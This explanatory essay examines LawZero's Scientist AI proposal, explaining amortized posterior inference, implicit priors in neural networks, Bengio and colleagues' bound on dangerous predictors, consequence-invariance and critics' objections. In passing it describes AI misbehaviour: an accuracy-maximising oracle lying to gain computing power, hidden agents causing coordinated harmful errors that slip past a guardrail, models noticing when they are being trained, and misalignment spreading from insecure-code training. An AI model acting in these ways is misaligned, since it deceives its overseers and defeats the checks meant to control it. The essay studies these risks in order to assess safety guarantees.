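The bandit simulation could use exact posteriors because it had only 1,024 theories. With 300 features instead of ten, there would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible lists of rewarded features, and Bayes' rule requires a sum over all of them. With a prior over all programs, no computer can calculate the sum even in principle. A real system has to approximate the posterior, and Scientist AI would do this with a neural network. The network's answers might then reflect a different prior from the one named in the certificate.

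### Training a network to approximate a posterior

Amortized inference does most of the computation in advance, by training one network on many examples so that it can answer each new question quickly. In the simplest version, a computer draws a theory from the stated prior, uses it to simulate a record and a next event, and shows the network only the record. The network gives a probability for each possible event, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the simulated event. For any given record, the average loss is lowest when the network's probability for each event matches how often that event follows the record in the simulations, which is the event's posterior probability.

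In the running example, if the computer picks theories A and B equally often, a perfectly trained network will output a risk of 0.0006 after 300 harmless actions. An output of 0.0003 would instead correspond to a prior of 0.29 on B. An auditor can repeat the check with other records. If the network correctly outputs 0.0028 after 100 harmless actions but outputs 0.0003 after 300, no single prior on A and B accounts for both outputs, so the network isn't updating by Bayes' rule.

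This check works only where someone can calculate the right answer. A network can also have a very low average loss and still be badly wrong about harm. Suppose the posterior risk is 0.01 for one question in 10,000, and the network answers 0.0001 each time. The error adds about 0.036 nats to the loss on those questions but only 0.0000036 to the average, so training does little to correct it. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.001 would let all those actions through. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues, therefore requires training to give questions about harm a guaranteed minimum weight. If those questions made up a tenth of the training, the same error would add 0.0036 to the average.

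### Priors that nobody wrote down

If training reached the lowest possible loss on every question, the network would match the posterior, whatever its starting point. Real training stops earlier and covers a tiny fraction of the possible questions. On the rest, the network's answers depend on its architecture and random starting weights, as well as on the data and the objective. The architecture and starting weights favour some answers over others before any evidence comes in, much as a prior does.

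A small network shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose it takes seven on/off features of a situation as input, gives each feature a random weight that is equally likely to be positive or negative, and predicts harm if the weights of the features that are on add up to more than zero. There are 128 possible situations and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible rules for sorting them into harmful and harmless. If every rule had the same prior, the rule "never harmful" would have a probability of 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸. The random network gives it a probability of 1 in 128, the chance that all seven weights are negative. But the network can never learn that harm occurs when exactly one of two features is on. That would require two positive weights whose sum is not positive, so this rule has a prior of zero. Adding a layer would remove this restriction.

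For deeper networks, researchers can draw the weights at random many times and count how often each rule turns up. In small networks, simple rules turn up far more often than complicated ones. This simplicity bias resembles a prior based on description length, but what counts as simple depends on the architecture. Nothing ensures that it matches what counts as simple in the programming language used to define a certificate's prior. Even between two programming languages, the description length of the same theory can differ by hundreds of bits.

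The priors of language models also come from their training text. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* mentions a finding by the AI company Anthropic that training on text about undesirable behaviour makes models more likely to behave that way. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, discuss models that learned to write insecure code and then misbehaved in many unrelated areas. Later work traced this to internal representations of "evil" characters that the models had acquired from their original training text. One explanation is that insecure code is evidence of a malicious author, and the original text had already given such authors some weight. If so, the models updated in a roughly Bayesian way, but nobody had chosen their prior over characters.

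A 2026 experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues, which LawZero lists among its research, found more direct signs of a prior. The researchers disturbed a language model's internal activity while it read a sentence, either by switching off part of it or by adding random noise, and then asked the model which they had done. One model, Qwen3-32B, could often tell without any examples. When the researchers gave it examples with the two labels swapped, its accuracy fell, which suggests that it already leaned towards the correct labels. A Bayesian with a firm prior would also resist false labels, so this is evidence that the model has a prior but not that it updates correctly. The experiment also matters for testing, because developers switch off activity in this way during training, and a model that notices this might be able to tell when it is being trained.

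### The Scientist AI safety argument

Scientist AI comes from LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit whose scientific director is Bengio. In its training text, measurements, program outputs and proven theorems count as facts. Almost everything else is recorded as something somebody said, so an article claiming that the Earth is flat shows only that its author made the claim. To explain that record, the network also has to estimate whether the Earth is flat. Developers can then ask it about the world directly, whereas an ordinary language model would tell them what a person might say.

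The safety argument involves four probability distributions, two over theories of the world and two over predictors. A predictor is the set of answers a network would give to every question it might face.

| Symbol | What it assigns probabilities to | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| P₀ | Theories and the events they describe | The stated prior |
| Pₙ | Theories and the events they describe | The posterior after n fixed records, which training tries to match |
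| μ | Predictors | What a network with random starting weights would answer |
| νₜ | Predictors | What a network would answer after t steps of training |

The certificate's prior is P₀, but training starts from μ. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective whose loss is zero only if the predictor matches Pₙ on every question. At zero loss, the network's predictions would not depend on μ. No real network will reach zero loss, so they ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor before that point.

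The designers first name a harmful event and set a limit. A predictor is dangerous if using it, with its guardrail in place, would raise the log odds of the event by more than the limit, compared with never answering at all. Next, they sort predictors into narrow bands with nearly equal loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band under μ, and let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. Then, at every step of training,

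probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

This holds because, in each band, the dangerous share after training is at most C times the initial share, and the initial share is at most R. The average over the bands where training might end up therefore cannot exceed C × R, however the networks move between bands.

If R is 10⁻¹² and C is 1,000, the bound is one in a billion. If training instead made half the predictors in that worst band dangerous, C would be at least 5 × 10¹¹ and the bound would be at least 0.5. The theorem holds either way, so the case for safety depends on arguments that R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice.

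### What the bound guarantees

The bound limits how often training goes wrong, not the probability of harm. A predictor that isn't dangerous may still raise the odds of harm by up to the limit. With a limit of 0.1, the odds can rise by about 10 per cent, for example from 0.001 to 0.0011.

The theorem also uses Pₙ to define which predictors are dangerous. Suppose the risk of a serious accident under Pₙ is 0.0001 if the system never answers and 0.00011 if it does. The log odds rise by 0.095, just within a limit of 0.1. Even if the true risk with the system in use is 0.05, the predictor still counts as safe, and perfect training would not change that. The theorem does not establish whether Pₙ assigns realistic probabilities to the hazards. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the paper, describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions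 and excludes deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes and larger agentic systems built on the predictor.

Even a perfect match with a well-informed Pₙ might not be enough, because the guardrail checks one answer at a time. If a thousand answers each raised the log odds of harm by 0.001 and the effects added up, the odds would be about 2.7 times higher. Bengio and colleagues must therefore also assume that a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the total within the limit. If that assumption fails, predictors very close to Pₙ may be dangerous too, and R could be close to 1.

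### Are dangerous predictors rare?

The same paper illustrates why R might be tiny with the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might require 100 wrong safety judgements for each, or 10,000 in all. If 1 per cent of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem itself doesn't assume independence.

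A network's errors are unlikely to be independent, because it uses the same weights to answer every question. If one predictor in 1,000 has learned that gentle language means low risk, that flaw could cause all 10,000 errors, and the share would be 10⁻³. In the extreme case of the seven-feature network, one random network in 128 overlooks harm in all 128 situations, which would be far rarer if the errors were independent. Simplicity bias therefore weakens the argument that coordinated errors must be rare, since one simple mistake can produce many of them.

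Bengio and colleagues reply that widespread errors raise the loss and so put a predictor in a different band. That doesn't reduce R, which is the largest share in any band, including bands with high loss. A refined version of their theorem avoids this problem by bounding each band separately:

dangerous share in a band after training ≤ exp(K + M + ln N − S)

Here S measures how rare each harmful pattern of errors is among predictors with similar loss, and N is the number of such patterns. M allows for starting weights that favour these patterns, and K allows for training that happens to favour them. Bengio and colleagues expect S to be by far the largest term, but warn that it can fall sharply if the harmful errors hardly affect the loss. Errors on rare questions about harm could easily be of this kind, which is why the minimum weight on those questions is so important. Starting weights can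 also help if they make an untrained network give every event a probability near one half, because the network then begins by overestimating rare harms.

The argument that C is small relies on consequence-invariance, which means that training scores a predictor on how well it explains a fixed set of past records and never on the effects of its answers. In an interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio contrasts this with older ideas for an "oracle" trained to maximise its future accuracy. Such an oracle might lie to people to get more computing power or to make the world easier to predict.

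Invariance requires training to treat two futures alike if they are interchangeable under P₀. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a number that goes up or down by one at each step and responds to the predictor's forecasts. An invariant predictor cannot steer the number towards 5, because −5 is equally probable under the prior. It can still steer the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image. Invariance therefore removes one reason for training to favour dangerous predictors, but it doesn't give a value for C. Training might still favour them by accident, for example if a shortcut that improves accuracy elsewhere also hides harm.

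The theorem compares a trained predictor with the extremely rare random networks that have an equally low loss, and those would be capable too. It is therefore weaker than Bengio made it sound in the interview, where he described the guarantee as protection against anything that a randomly initialised network could achieve only with incredible luck. Training is supposed to produce abilities that random networks almost never have, such as weather forecasting. Nobody could find enough of the low-loss networks by random sampling to measure how many are dangerous.

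Bengio and colleagues propose training many networks independently and searching for dangerous ones with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it. Testers would need about 3,000 independent training runs without a dangerous result to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one run in 1,000 produces a dangerous predictor. For the largest models, even a few runs would be very expensive. Testers would also need some substitute for Pₙ, since the definition of a dangerous predictor depends on it.

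### A neutral prior and neutral data

The argument requires the prior P₀ and the records to be neutral. The prior should be broad, for example by favouring causal models with short descriptions, and nobody should have chosen the records to produce a particular effect. Theories then gain or lose weight only according to how well they explain the records, regardless of what would happen if someone used the resulting predictor.

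Testing for consequence-invariance cannot show whether a trained network has the prior its certificate names. Bengio and colleagues prove that Pₙ is consequence-invariant, but their proof works for any prior, because it considers only exchanges of futures that leave P₀ unchanged. If someone rigs P₀ to make a dangerous product look safe, exchanging the safe and harmful futures would change P₀, so the proof does not consider that exchange and the rigged posterior still counts as consequence-invariant. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that consequence-invariance provides neutrality "only up to the evenness of the prior".

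If theories involving a malicious agent came to dominate the posterior, Bengio and colleagues expect that developers would notice when they asked the predictor to explain the records. They add that such a posterior would predict the harm the agent was going to do, so the guardrail would become more cautious. This is a good answer if the agent belongs to the world that the theory describes, but it doesn't address the beings in Christiano's argument about the universal prior, who could deliberately predict a low probability of harm for a dangerous action.

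The records can mislead even if they are all true. For example, a developer might supply 300 harmless actions from an unusually quiet month. The framework treats the choice of records as part of the evidence, so a posterior could in principle discount a suspicious selection, but only if theories of biased selection have enough prior weight. Bengio and colleagues think harmful selection would be difficult to arrange and very unlikely to happen by accident, and they do not analyze deliberate attacks.

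An auditor could partly test neutrality by training several smaller predictors, some using a different language for measuring description length and others each leaving out a different source of records. If dropping one source moved the estimated risk of an action from 0.0006 to 0.002, the auditor would want to know who had chosen that source and why. The auditor could also swap the names of two companies throughout the records and check that their risk estimates swapped too. These tests can expose favouritism or a fragile result, but they cannot show which of two reasonable languages is the neutral choice. Outside approval of the prior, as in drug trials, would at least keep the developer from making that choice alone.

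### Criticism and replies

Critics have also asked whether a system that only reads records can learn what causes what. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post about the earlier proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argues that nobody can deduce the correct causal model without taking actions or making causal assumptions. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, for example that causes generally come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly.

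Causal assumptions are part of the prior, so this dispute affects the certificate directly. Suppose a plant's records show high pressure whenever a certain valve is open. Opening the valve may raise the pressure, or high pressure may force the valve open. If both theories fit the records equally well, P₀ determines how dangerous opening the valve looks. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the predictor could learn from records of what other agents did and what happened next. An engineer's log of opening the valve at low pressure would settle this case, but no such log exists for an action nobody has tried.

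Dung and Mai compare seven safety techniques against seven ways they might fail, and find Scientist AI one of the two with the fewest weaknesses. They worry most that it will be much less capable than conventional AI for the foreseeable future, which would give companies strong incentives not to use it. Bengio expects similar costs, because only the objective and the data format would change, and thinks more structured reasoning might even make the system more capable. Nobody has yet trained a large Scientist AI that could settle the question.

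Dung and Mai also suspect that agency may emerge in any sufficiently capable system. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden agent in the network could do serious harm only through a coordinated pattern of errors, which the training objective penalises. The strength of that reply depends on the arguments that R and C are small.

A related objection is that a network may encode information that its answers don't reveal. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio explains that developers normally need examples of a variable before they can ask a model about it, and they have no examples of hidden causes. LawZero addresses this by expressing the hidden causes in ordinary language, so that the network can apply what it has learned about words to new questions. Bengio and colleagues accept that this solves only part of the problem, because a network may also encode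 beliefs that it cannot express in words.

The guarantee also depends on training from random weights. If developers started from an existing language model, that model's training would determine μ, and dangerous predictors might no longer be rare at the start. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that fine-tuning an existing model would lose the guarantee but might still make the model more honest. LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy at the time of the interview. It can afford to train small models (under about 10 billion weights) from scratch, but Bengio says a full-scale version would need money from companies, governments or philanthropists. He expects the first guardrails to be rough systems that the mathematics probably doesn't cover.
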